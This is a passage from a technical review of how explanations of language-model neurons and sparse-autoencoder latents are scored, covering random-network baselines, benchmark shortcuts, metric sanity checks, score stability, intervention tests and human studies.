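A latent that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on four different words has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random ones it tended to be lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers.

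The noise control had high entropy throughout, so high entropy alone is not evidence of learning, and entropy is more informative when combined with the score. In the random versions of the largest model, latents that responded to many different tokens tended to score badly. In the trained version, some latents that responded to many tokens scored well, as one would expect of a latent for a concept that several words can express.

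The main results held with more training text and with dictionaries of several widths, but they come from one family of models, one collection of text and one explainer. They also concern SAE latents, so they are only indirect evidence about scores for neurons.

### A statistical test against chance

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, want comparisons with random networks to become a routine statistical test. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon in an MRI scanner photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so some looked significant by chance.

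The proposed test starts with a statistic for the trained network, such as the average score of its latents. The experimenter then repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 random networks. If none of them matches the trained network, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If one does, p rises to 2/21, or about 0.095, which is not significant.

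They tried the test on probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. When the task was to identify parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers passed. These experiments did not include autointerp scores, so the overlap that Heap and colleagues found is the closest evidence of how those scores would do on the test.

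Méloux and colleagues call this test "a very low bar" because it doesn't solve a deeper problem, which is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same observations equally well. For example, "names of months" and "words for months and seasons" would both do far better than chance, so the test can't show which is right.

### Good scores without a description

A scoring model might also find the right answers from the way the test examples are put together. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, looked for such clues with explanation-free rules, which score an example by its layout alone, without using the description or the words of the text.

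The main case is a set of fuzzing results on Neuronpedia for SAE latents from GPT-2 small. Each latent has 20 excerpts that activate it and five that don't. The activating excerpts are normally 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so this falls on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of them.

Fuzzing requires marking some tokens in each excerpt. In an activating excerpt, Neuronpedia's code marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the excerpt's highest, which nearly always includes the ninth token. An inactive excerpt has no activations to guide the marking, so the code picks positions at random. However, it resets the random number generator to the same seed each time, so it keeps picking the same positions, which almost never include the ninth.

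A scorer can therefore do well by answering "yes" whenever the ninth token has a mark. Chen measured this with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct examples accepted and the share of incorrect examples rejected. On 500 randomly chosen latents, the rule scored 0.979. The language models that had done the original scoring, mostly Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, averaged 0.838.

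A scorer can also tell activating excerpts from inactive ones by counting the marks. The code gives each inactive excerpt as many marks as the activating excerpts have active tokens on average, but it leaves weakly active tokens unmarked in the activating excerpts. As a result, inactive excerpts average 3.6 marks and activating ones 1.9. A rule based only on this count scored 0.969.

Neuronpedia stored the excerpts and the verdicts but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the code and had to infer which version had produced them. If the inferred seed is wrong, the marks in the inactive excerpts were in other positions. With positions drawn at random, the ninth-token rule would score 0.880 and beat the language models on only 523 of 1,001 scoring runs, which is not a significant difference. The count rule's result is more secure because it doesn't depend on the positions.

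Other collections of test data had clues of their own.

| Test data | Rule | Rule's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small latents, Neuronpedia | "Yes" if the ninth token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2 small latents, Neuronpedia | Based on the number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B latents, Neuronpedia | Based on the number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| GPT-2 small latents, EleutherAI's current code | "Yes" unless one fixed position has a mark | 0.978 | None available |
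| GPT-2 XL neurons, OpenAI | Predicts activation throughout the first five excerpts | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The last row gives simulation scores and the others give balanced accuracy. The Gemma result covers only 12 latents. The excerpts for these latents are longer and not centred on the peak, so the ninth-token trick has no equivalent there. A rule based on the centre token scored only 0.552.

For each neuron, OpenAI's data lists the five excerpts with the highest activations first. Chen's rule predicts 1 for every token in those five and 0 for every token in the rest. Even this crude prediction can score above zero, as a small example shows. Suppose two excerpts have ten tokens each, and the neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in the first excerpt and 0 everywhere else. If we predict 1 throughout the first excerpt and 0 throughout the second, the correlation is 5 / √(95 × 5), or about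 0.23, even though the prediction doesn't identify which token activates the neuron.

In general, a simulation score has one part that comes from differences within excerpts and another that comes from differences between them:

score = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between excerpt averages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. r_b is the correlation between the real and predicted excerpt averages, and r_w is the correlation between what remains after subtracting those averages from each token's value. In the example, r_b and η̂ are both 1 and r_w contributes nothing, so the score equals η.

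On 400 of OpenAI's neurons, the rule averaged a pooled correlation of 0.227, and GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160. A pooled correlation of this size is therefore weak evidence that a simulator can predict which tokens activate a neuron. The comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 used a shortcut, because GPT-4 never received the excerpts in that order and Chen chose the rule after seeing the data.

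Similarly, the fuzzing clues would matter less if the language models had not used them. Chen looked at the few examples where the ninth-token clue pointed to the wrong answer. For each of three scoring models, there were 11 correct examples without a mark on the ninth token and five incorrect examples with one. The models accepted nine or ten of the 11 and rejected all five, so they were usually right when the clue was wrong. These numbers are very small, though. The models also did somewhat better on latents where the count rule did well, so they may have used the number of marks to some extent.

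A model trained to predict where latents activate can achieve most of its score without their descriptions. Chen trained a small text model on this task using Neuronpedia excerpts. With descriptions, it scored 0.526 on latents it had not seen in training. A copy that never received descriptions scored 0.438, or 83 per cent as much.

#### Removing the clues

To remove the position clue, Chen cut 64-token excerpts from ordinary web text, with the peak at a random position. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answer options instead of writing text. Over 49 latents, its average simulation score was 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with descriptions shuffled between latents. The best single position scored only 0.015, so no single position could explain this result. Most of the 0.331 came from differences within excerpts. Llama 3.1 8B, a much more widely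 available model, scored 0.194 with the right descriptions and 0.019 with shuffled ones. These results are some of the best evidence that simulation scores can depend on what a description says.

Jev averaged 0.478 on the Neuronpedia excerpts, compared with 0.331 on the other set for the same latents. It still scored lower on the Neuronpedia excerpts than a rule that predicts activation only on the ninth token, which scored about 0.72. The position clue may not account for the whole gap between Jev's two averages, because the two sets of excerpts also differ in length and in their share of inactive text.

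A clue can raise every score without changing which latents rank highest. To test whether this clue had changed the ranking, Chen decided in advance to count it as harmful if Jev's scores on the Neuronpedia excerpts had a higher rank correlation with the ninth-token rule than with Jev's scores on ordinary text. The correlations were 0.512 with the rule and 0.732 with the scores on ordinary text, so the test did not show that the clue had reordered the latents.

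This is reassuring for anyone who has used Neuronpedia scores to rank latents, but the test was not very sensitive. When Chen tried it on artificial rankings, it detected harm only once the clue had a weight of about 0.6 in the mixture. The test also used only one scorer and one SAE. Chen did not test comparisons between SAEs or between pipelines, where a clue that raises one set of scores more than the other could change the result.

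Chen recommends reporting every score alongside the score of the best rule that doesn't use the explanation. For fuzzing, the marks in inactive excerpts should follow the same distribution as the marks in activating ones, so that no rule based on the marks alone can beat chance. Chen proved that this would work but did not build such a test.

The experiment also showed that the activations depend heavily on whether the input includes the special token that marks the beginning of a text in GPT-2 small. When Chen recomputed the Neuronpedia activations, their median correlation with the stored values was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it. Testing whether a description is correct therefore requires everyone to compute the activations in the same way.

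### Descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

The sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* damage a correct description, whereas the earlier experiments changed the network, the test examples or the pairing of descriptions with latents. The missing-labels test removes the label from a random half of the inputs that fit the description, which makes the description too narrow. The extra-labels test adds the label to randomly chosen inputs until twice as many have it, which makes the description too broad. A good metric should give a lower score in both cases.

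Consider a neuron that activates on 10 out of 100,000 tokens, and a correct description that fits the same ten.

| | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits the description, neuron activates | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Fits the description, neuron inactive | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Doesn't fit, neuron activates | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Doesn't fit, neuron inactive | 99,990 | 99,990 | 99,980 |

We can compute several common metrics from these counts. Recall is the share of activating tokens that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting tokens that activate the neuron. Accuracy is the share of all tokens on which the description and the neuron agree. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

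| Metric | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.9999 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.99995 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Recall doesn't detect when a description has been made too broad, and precision doesn't detect when it has been made too narrow. Accuracy hardly changes in either case because nearly all tokens neither fit the description nor activate the neuron. This imbalance causes most of the failures in the study. Metrics that work when a neuron activates on a tenth of inputs can fail when it activates on very few, and SAEs are trained to have latents that activate rarely.

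To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than 0.001 for over 90 per cent of neurons in both tests, on real networks and in simulations. Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, IoU and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy and AUROC, two common ways of reporting fuzzing results, failed the extra-labels test. This fits EleutherAI's warning that fuzzing and detection favour broad descriptions.

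Correlation passed only when the inputs were sampled uniformly. When half of the 50 inputs came from the top 0.2 per cent of activations and half were random, the extra labels lowered the score for only 60 per cent of real neurons, compared with 99.9 per cent under uniform sampling. This is because, as in Huang and colleagues' example of "2000 and 2001", a few random inputs seldom include one that the broad description gets wrong. The usual simulation score relies on such a mixture, so it fails this test, though its formula would pass on uniformly sampled text.

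The study also compared the metrics on neurons whose functions are known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, each of which has to respond to one class. A good metric should rank the correct pairings of neurons and descriptions above the incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, and F1 and IoU 0.81. Correlation with the mixed sample scored only 0.66. The simple checks therefore seem to predict fairly well which metrics work, at least on output neurons. Hidden neurons may be harder because they don't have to match a class that people have named.

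A metric that passes these checks can still have other faults. Cosine similarity, for example, is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. The checks also use reliable labels for which inputs fit a description. In autointerp, a language model usually supplies those labels, and a sound metric can't correct the model's mistakes.

### Changing the procedure

A score should also change little when an experimenter changes something unimportant. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tests this on SAE latents from one layer of Pythia-160M and one layer of Apertus-8B. The experiments separately vary the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini) and the wording of the description. The metrics include simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether a latent's high activations are confined to text that fits the description.

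The main measure of stability is the intraclass correlation,

ICC = V_between / (V_between + V_within)

where V_between is the variance between different latents and V_within is the variance of the same latent's scores when the procedure changes. If the first is 0.03 and the second 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the study counts as good. Anything below 0.5 is poor. The first figure in each cell below is for Pythia-160M and the second for Apertus-8B.

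| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

Rewording barely changes simulation and detection scores, as it should. It does change fuzzing scores, which is a bad sign for a metric that is supposed to depend on meaning. Simulation scores depend much more on which examples are drawn than on wording. An ICC near zero means that two scores of the same latent are no more alike than scores of two different latents.

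The study then compares these effects with the effect of changing the type of SAE, which is often what researchers want to measure. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the draw of examples accounts for 59 per cent of the variance and the type of SAE for less than 7 per cent. The type of SAE has its largest effect in detection on Apertus-8B, where it accounts for 11 per cent of the variance and the collection of text for 50 per cent.

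This is a serious problem for anyone picking out individual latents. With simulation, detection or purity, the ten best latents under one draw overlapped with the ten best under another about as much as chance would predict, or less. The "most interpretable" latents in a case study may therefore just be the ones that happened to get easy examples.

Some of the variation reflects real differences between datasets. For example, a latent that responds to computer code may deserve different scores on GitHub and on Wikipedia. But such differences can't explain much of the instability between the Pile and C4, because both are general collections of text. The study used only one scoring model and at most 267 latents per condition, and its design makes the percentages approximate. A small effect of SAE type could also mean that the three types really are about equally interpretable.

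Averages over many latents vary less than individual scores because random variation from sampling partly cancels out. Across the four collections of text, the average detection score on Pythia-160M ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688. The average simulation score ranged from 0.567 to 0.705, which is enough to make two layers or models appear different if researchers test them on different text.

### Repeatable scores without ground truth

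Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, also found that averages are fairly repeatable. The paper audits SAEBench, the standard set of tests for comparing SAEs, which includes an autointerp score based on detection. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE from Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. The autointerp score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004. Two single runs must therefore differ by at least 2.776 × √2 × 0.004, or about 0.016, for the difference to be reliable at the 95 per cent level. The factor 2.776 comes from the t distribution for five runs.

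A score can be repeatable but not useful for choosing between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one type of SAE, each from three random starting points, and scored them at ten stages of training. A metric is useful here only if its scores differ more between variants than across starting points and stages. Only seven of 34 metrics clearly met this condition. Four of them measure how well the SAE reconstructs activations, and the autointerp score is not among the seven. Perhaps the autointerp score is too noisy, or perhaps the variants are equally interpretable, but we can't tell which without knowing how interpretable they really are.

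Chanin points out that even an arbitrary function of an SAE's latents could give repeatable scores that differ between SAEs. The audit therefore includes a third test, on synthetic activations whose true features are known. This let Chanin measure how well each SAE had recovered these features and check whether a metric gave better SAEs higher scores. The test exposed a serious fault in one metric, spurious correlation removal, which gave better SAEs lower scores at some settings.

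The autointerp score could not be included in this test. The synthetic features are directions in a vector space with no associated text, so an explainer has no excerpts to work from, and no description in words could be right or wrong. Ground truth for autointerp has to include a feature's meaning as well as its direction.

Without that, a false description can pass all of these controls. For example, a neuron might activate equally on every month name and on nothing else, but be described as "words for months and seasons". If a large sample of ordinary text contains 1,000 month names and 100 words for seasons, the correlation is about √(1,000 / 1,100), or 0.95. Shuffled descriptions would score near zero, no rule based on position would score close to 0.95, and the score would hardly change with a new draw or a new wording. The correct description would score higher, at 1, but only if someone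 had thought of it. A researcher who has only the false description would see a score of 0.95 and have no reason to doubt the description, because correct descriptions also score below 1 whenever the simulator makes mistakes.

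## Tests that change a neuron's activation

The controls so far change the text, the description or the whole network, but do not directly change the neuron's activation. They therefore test only what makes a neuron activate, and two neurons that activate on the same month names can affect the output differently. To test a claim about a neuron's effect on the output, an experimenter has to change its activation and observe the model's output, a procedure researchers call an intervention.

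### The ablation score

The ablation score that Bills and colleagues defined alongside the simulation score is based on an intervention of this kind. Atkinson and Feucht, who call it the gold standard of the two methods, give the formula as

ablation score = 1 − E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = s(x)) ‖ m(x))] / E[AvgJSD(m(x, n = μ) ‖ m(x))]

Here x is a text and m(x) is the model's normal output on it, a probability distribution over the next token at every position. The neuron is n, its simulated activations are s(x), and its average activation over all tokens is μ. So m(x, n = s(x)) is the output with the simulated activations in place, and m(x, n = μ) is the output with the neuron held at its average. AvgJSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two outputs, averaged over positions, and E is an average over texts. For two distributions P and Q with midpoint M = (P + Q)/2, the divergence is

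JSD(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

which is zero when P and Q are the same and grows as they move apart.

Suppose holding the month neuron at its average changes the output by 0.010, and using the predictions from "names of months" changes it by 0.002. The score is 1 − 0.002/0.010, or 0.8. A score of 1 means the predictions leave the output unchanged, and a score of 0 means they change it as much as the average does.

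The ablation score takes a lot of compute because it needs extra runs of the subject model for every neuron. Bills and colleagues found that the correlation was a reasonable proxy for it.

Even a perfect ablation score would not show how the neuron changes the output. The score gives more weight to tokens where the neuron matters to the output, but it still tests a description of the neuron's inputs. The description "names of months" could score 1 even if nobody knew whether the neuron makes a year or a comma more likely as the next token. If the neuron has no effect at all, both divergences are zero and the score is undefined.

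### Testing the best explanations of GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues tested the input claim and the effect claim separately. For the input claim, they randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose explanations had a simulation score of at least 0.8. These 1,700 are the top 0.6 per cent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, so the test covers the explanations for which GPT-4's confidence was highest.

For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and wrote a sentence around each one. If the explanation is right, the neuron should activate on all of them. To test for activations that the explanation misses, Huang and colleagues searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the activating words fit the explanation. They checked the results by hand, found over 95 per cent of the sentences valid, and left out the invalid and ambiguous ones.

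The average precision was 0.64 and the average recall 0.50, so the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the words that fit their explanations, and about half of the text that activated them did not fit. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero when the explanations were paired with random neurons. The explanations therefore contain information about the neurons, but much less than one would expect from a score of 0.8. The test is strict, because it counts any activation above zero.

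Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the simulation score. All 300 simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation. Still, the result gives no reason to trust an explanation that scored 0.95 over one that scored 0.8.

One of the neurons had the explanation "years, specifically four-digit years". It activated on "1959" in a sentence about Castro taking power in Cuba, but not on "2003" in a sentence about a re-entry. It also activated in a sentence that mentions no year, about the need to revamp a website.

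Some of the errors suggest a better explanation. A neuron described as "days of the week" consistently activated on "Google" and "Facebook" after the word "on", and the days it missed had no "on" before them. Another neuron, described as "small or minor changes", activated about as strongly on words such as "drastic" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues inspected 100 explanations that had missed activations and found at least six where the neuron responded to the opposite of the described concept. More often, the neuron responded to a coherent but unrelated concept, as a polysemantic neuron would.

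A group of neurons with similar explanations might represent a concept better than any one of them. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of several neurons and measured how well it predicted whether a word fit the explanation.

| Neurons in the probe | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, neurons with the most similar explanations | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
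| F1, random neurons | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

The probe improves as the group grows, but so does a probe on random neurons. With 16 neurons, choosing them by their explanations rather than at random adds only 0.04.

#### Swapping one year for another

Huang and colleagues tested the effect claim with interchange interventions, which give a neuron the activation that it has on a different input. Their example is a neuron that supposedly represents years. The model outputs 2024 after "The year after 2023 is" and 2001 after "The year after 2000 is". The experimenter records the neuron's activation z in the prompt about 2000, then runs the prompt about 2023 again with the neuron fixed at z and everything else computed as usual. If the rest of the model gets the year from this neuron, the output should change to 2001. If the output is still 2024, the neuron does not play that role in this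 task.

For a base input b (here the prompt about 2023), a source input s (the prompt about 2000) and a neuron a in model M, the requirement is

output of M on b, with a set to z = output of M on s

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs for which this holds.

The experiments covered six concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, time expressions and plurals. About 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations, or 27 per cent, mention one of them. Each concept had two tasks, such as completing "The capital of Canada is", and each task had 256 pairs of prompts. GPT-2 XL had to answer every prompt correctly before the swaps began.

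Because changing one neuron might not be enough to change an answer, Huang and colleagues swapped the activations of groups of neurons. They ranked the neurons in a layer by how confidently the explanations linked them to the concept, then swapped the top 1 per cent, the top 6 per cent, and so on up to the whole layer. They compared this with swapping random neurons and the neurons whose activations best tracked the concept in the test prompts.

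Editing neurons chosen by their explanations had about as much effect as editing random neurons. The only exception was number explanations, and even there, choosing neurons by their activations worked far better.

The comparison with choosing neurons by their activations shows that the test can succeed. In the first layer, the 20 per cent of neurons (1,280) that best tracked a concept accounted for 80 per cent of the effect of swapping the entire layer. But Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. In the middle and later layers, swapping whole layers had an effect only when several consecutive layers were swapped together.

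For some of the explanations, a neuron can fail this test even if the explanation is correct. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on every year and 0 on everything else, and makes the model answer with a year rather than some other word. "Years" would describe it perfectly, but swapping its activation between 2023 and 2000 would replace 5 with 5, so the neuron would fail. The results are therefore strong evidence that these explanations do not show where GPT-2 XL stores a particular year or city, but weaker evidence that the neurons have nothing to do with years or cities.

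### Variables in a known algorithm

*MIB* (2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, specifies the expected result of a swap more precisely. The experimenter writes a simple algorithm for a task and asks which part of the model holds each of the algorithm's variables. In an algorithm for adding two-digit numbers, one variable records whether to carry the one. It equals 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. If we force it to 0 while adding 17 and 25, the algorithm returns 32 instead of 42.

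Swapping activations between two runs of a model tests whether a method has found a variable, such as the carry in addition. The experimenter uses the method to choose the parts of a layer's activations that might hold the carry, then copies those parts from the model's run on 30 + 47, which has no carry, into its run on 17 + 25, which has one. The method passes if the model now answers 32 instead of 42.

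These parts can be SAE latents or the layer's standard dimensions, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. For both, *MIB* uses the same training procedure to select the ones that best reproduce the algorithm's behaviour. The SAE latents did no better than the standard dimensions. This is some evidence against the view that SAEs recover the variables a model computes with, but the SAEs came from general-purpose public collections, and SAEs trained on text closer to the tasks might have done better. The standard dimensions also differ from the neurons that OpenAI described, which sit inside each layer and have their own nonlinear step.

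Another method, distributed alignment search, uses the algorithm's predictions to learn new directions in the activations instead of starting from a fixed dictionary. One test used multiple-choice questions, where the model might track the right answer's position, its letter, or both. Suppose the right answer to one question is second in a list labelled A to D, and the right answer to another is third in a list labelled P to S. Copying the position from the second question into the first should give C, while copying the letter should give R. The method separated the two variables in many layers. Copying the entire activation did poorly on average because it moves both variables at once.

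*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a later competition on the same benchmark, in which methods that used nonlinear functions of the activations did substantially better. A nonlinear function may describe the model's representation more accurately, but it can also more easily fit whatever algorithm the experimenter supplies, so the higher score is hard to interpret.

The variables in *MIB* are known because someone wrote the algorithm that contains them, but it is a hypothesis that the model uses the same algorithm. A low score could mean that the method was applied to the wrong part of the model, or that the model solves the problem another way and has no such variable.

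*Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports a similar result in models of formal languages, whose strings follow explicit rules. SAEs trained on these models had latents with recognisable meanings, but changing the latents did not have the intended effects. SAEs trained with a modified objective, which used the structure of the data, had latents with predictable effects.

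### Describing the effect directly

If explanations of a unit's inputs predict its effects poorly, one remedy is to write the description from the effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared two ways of doing this with the usual method, in which the explainer describes a unit from the texts that activate it most.

The first, VocabProj, multiplies the unit's direction by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into token scores. This shows which tokens the unit would promote or suppress if it acted on the output directly, and an explainer summarises the 50 it would promote most and the 50 it would suppress most. The method takes one matrix multiplication and no text, but it does not account for what later layers might do with the unit's output.

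The second, TokenChange, is an intervention. It runs 32 short texts through the model, fixes the unit at a high activation, and gives the explainer the tokens whose scores change most.

The experimenters then tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the experimenters amplified the unit while the subject model continued open-ended prompts, and did the same with two random units. The description passed if a judge who saw it and the three sets of text could pick the set that came from the described unit. Random guessing would pass half of the descriptions on the first test and a third on the second.

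On neurons from Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, the usual method passed the input test 86 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for VocabProj and 74 per cent for TokenChange. These two output-based methods did better than the usual method on the output test. For latents in the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, they passed 55 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the usual method. Combining input and output information generally did best on both tests.

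These results support writing separate descriptions of inputs and effects, but none of the methods comes close to describing effects reliably. The output test also resembles the procedure that produced the TokenChange descriptions, since both fix the unit at a high activation. A description could pass because it correctly predicts what the unit does when artificially amplified, which may differ from what it does at normal activation levels.

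#### Reading effects from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, described SAE latents from the weights alone and then tested the descriptions by switching latents off. They compared the model's token vectors with the direction each latent reads from, to predict which input tokens activate it, and with the direction it writes, to predict which output tokens it promotes. They called a latent semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One such latent promotes "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

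About a quarter of latents in two Gemma-2 models met this standard on the output side. The exact share means little, because Liu and Deng set the thresholds at the median of one chosen layer. The pattern across layers is more informative, and it held when they changed the thresholds. In Gemma-2, semantic latents were most common near the beginning and end of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that qualified by their output tokens rose from near zero in the first layers to over 50 per cent in the last. The share that qualified by their input tokens started high and fell to almost zero after the first third of the model. Liu and Deng attribute the difference between the models to Gemma-2 using the same token vectors for input and output, while Llama uses separate sets.

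An input-based method like OpenAI's could therefore show a decline with depth in Llama even if latents were only changing from recognising tokens to predicting them.

To check the output side, Liu and Deng took 100 semantic latents per layer, set each to zero on the text that activated it most, and measured the change in the score of the token it was supposed to promote. They compared each with a non-semantic latent from the same layer that was active at the same position and wrote with similar strength. The semantic latent had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, with median changes of 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic latents. This is good evidence that the weights identify a real effect on the output. It does not validate the input side, because setting a latent to zero does not test what activates it.

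They also found latents that mainly influence attention in the next layer, by changing which earlier tokens a position attends to or how much attention a position receives. Removing a latent that changes which tokens a position attends to altered the relevant attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a matched latent. A list of the tokens a latent promotes would not show this effect.

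### Effects that are hidden, artificial or ambiguous

An intervention can fail to reveal a neuron's role because other neurons do the same job. Suppose two neurons both detect the end of a sentence, and either is enough to make the model capitalize the next word. Switching off only one changes nothing, so each looks useless when tested alone, but switching off both removes the capital. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, make the same point about features that a model uses but can do without.

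A result in *MIB* may be an example of this on a larger scale. One method measures exactly how the output changes when each connection in a model is replaced on its own, and keeps the connections with the largest effects. On a task where the model must work out which of two people a sentence refers to, these connections reproduced GPT-2's behaviour with an error of 0.02, compared with 0.75 for random connections. In Qwen-2.5 the error was 0.49, while a method that only approximates these effects had an error of 0.02. *MIB* suggests that effects measured one at a time may not predict what happens when many connections change together. But the exact method is slow and had fewer examples to work with, which could also explain the result.

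The opposite problem is an effect that exists only because of the intervention. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case, originally from Makelov and colleagues, that we can reproduce with two neurons. The first is 1 when a sentence is positive and −1 when it is negative, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second could change the answer, but is 0 on all normal text. If we take a direction that gives the two neurons equal weight and copy the activation along it from a positive sentence into a negative one, the pair changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron, which changes the answer. We could then conclude that we have found where the model represents sentiment, even though the model never uses this route without the intervention.

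Swapping a single neuron cannot transfer activation to another neuron in this way, but it can still produce a combination of activations that no real text would. The risk is greater when an experimenter amplifies a unit far beyond its usual range. SAEs add a further complication, because replacing a layer's activations with an edited reconstruction also removes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct. Experimenters can avoid this by adding only the edit to the original activation:

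h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where h is the original activation, D contains the dictionary's directions, and z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit. This isolates the effect of the edit, but the result may still be a state that the model never reaches.

A real effect through a route the model does use can also fit more than one description. In the addition example, the swap from 30 + 47 changed the answer to 17 + 25 from 42 to 32, as expected if the variable records the carry. But we would expect the same change if it recorded whether both final digits are at least 5, since that is true of 7 and 5 but not of 0 and 7. A pair such as 12 + 13 and 19 + 22 can distinguish the two descriptions, because the second sum carries although one of its final digits is only 2. Copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the first answer from 25 to 35, while copying the other variable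 should leave it at 25.

For addition, an experimenter can fairly easily think of rival descriptions and choose pairs that distinguish them. For an arbitrary neuron in GPT-2 XL, the experimenter starts with one description from an explainer and usually has no list of alternatives. A successful swap rules out only the descriptions that predict a different answer on the pairs tested, so the choice of pairs matters as much as the choice of excerpts does for the simulation score.

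## Human judgements of neurons and explanations

If we can't tell from scores and interventions which description of a neuron is right, people may be able to judge. Researchers have given people three kinds of task. In a prediction task, people see examples of what activates a unit and predict its response to new inputs. In a rating task, they receive a description and judge what it fits. In a writing task, they study examples and write their own description.

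Experimenters can check people's predictions of a unit's activation, because they can compute the activation on any input, but this task doesn't produce a description of the unit. If people are asked to write a description instead, there is no known correct description to compare theirs with.

### Predicting which image activates a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used a prediction task to test whether people understand units better in larger vision models. A participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least, and picks which of two new images activates the unit more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 0.5 on average.

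The study covered 767 units in nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). To test the effect of training data, it compared two architectures trained on about a million ImageNet photographs with the same architectures trained on 400 million samples from the LAION dataset. More than 1,900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, gave over 130,000 responses. The results use only the 76,000 responses that passed quality checks.

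Participants were correct about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and neither larger models nor larger datasets improved their accuracy. The newest architectures, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, the oldest, but most differences between models were not statistically significant. The experimenters chose enough units to detect a difference of ten percentage points, so they may have missed smaller ones.

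There was no general trend with depth either. In seven of the models, a layer's position did not correlate significantly with its score. In the two models trained on LAION, later layers scored higher, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.64, whereas OpenAI found that scores declined with depth in GPT-2 XL.

A score of 80 per cent overstates how well people understood the units, because the new images came from the extremes of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two models with less extreme images, starting at the 99th percentile of activation, and performance dropped sharply. Performance fell almost to chance when the examples were synthetic images generated to activate the unit as much as possible. The units that people found easiest at the extremes were not reliably the easiest in the harder versions.

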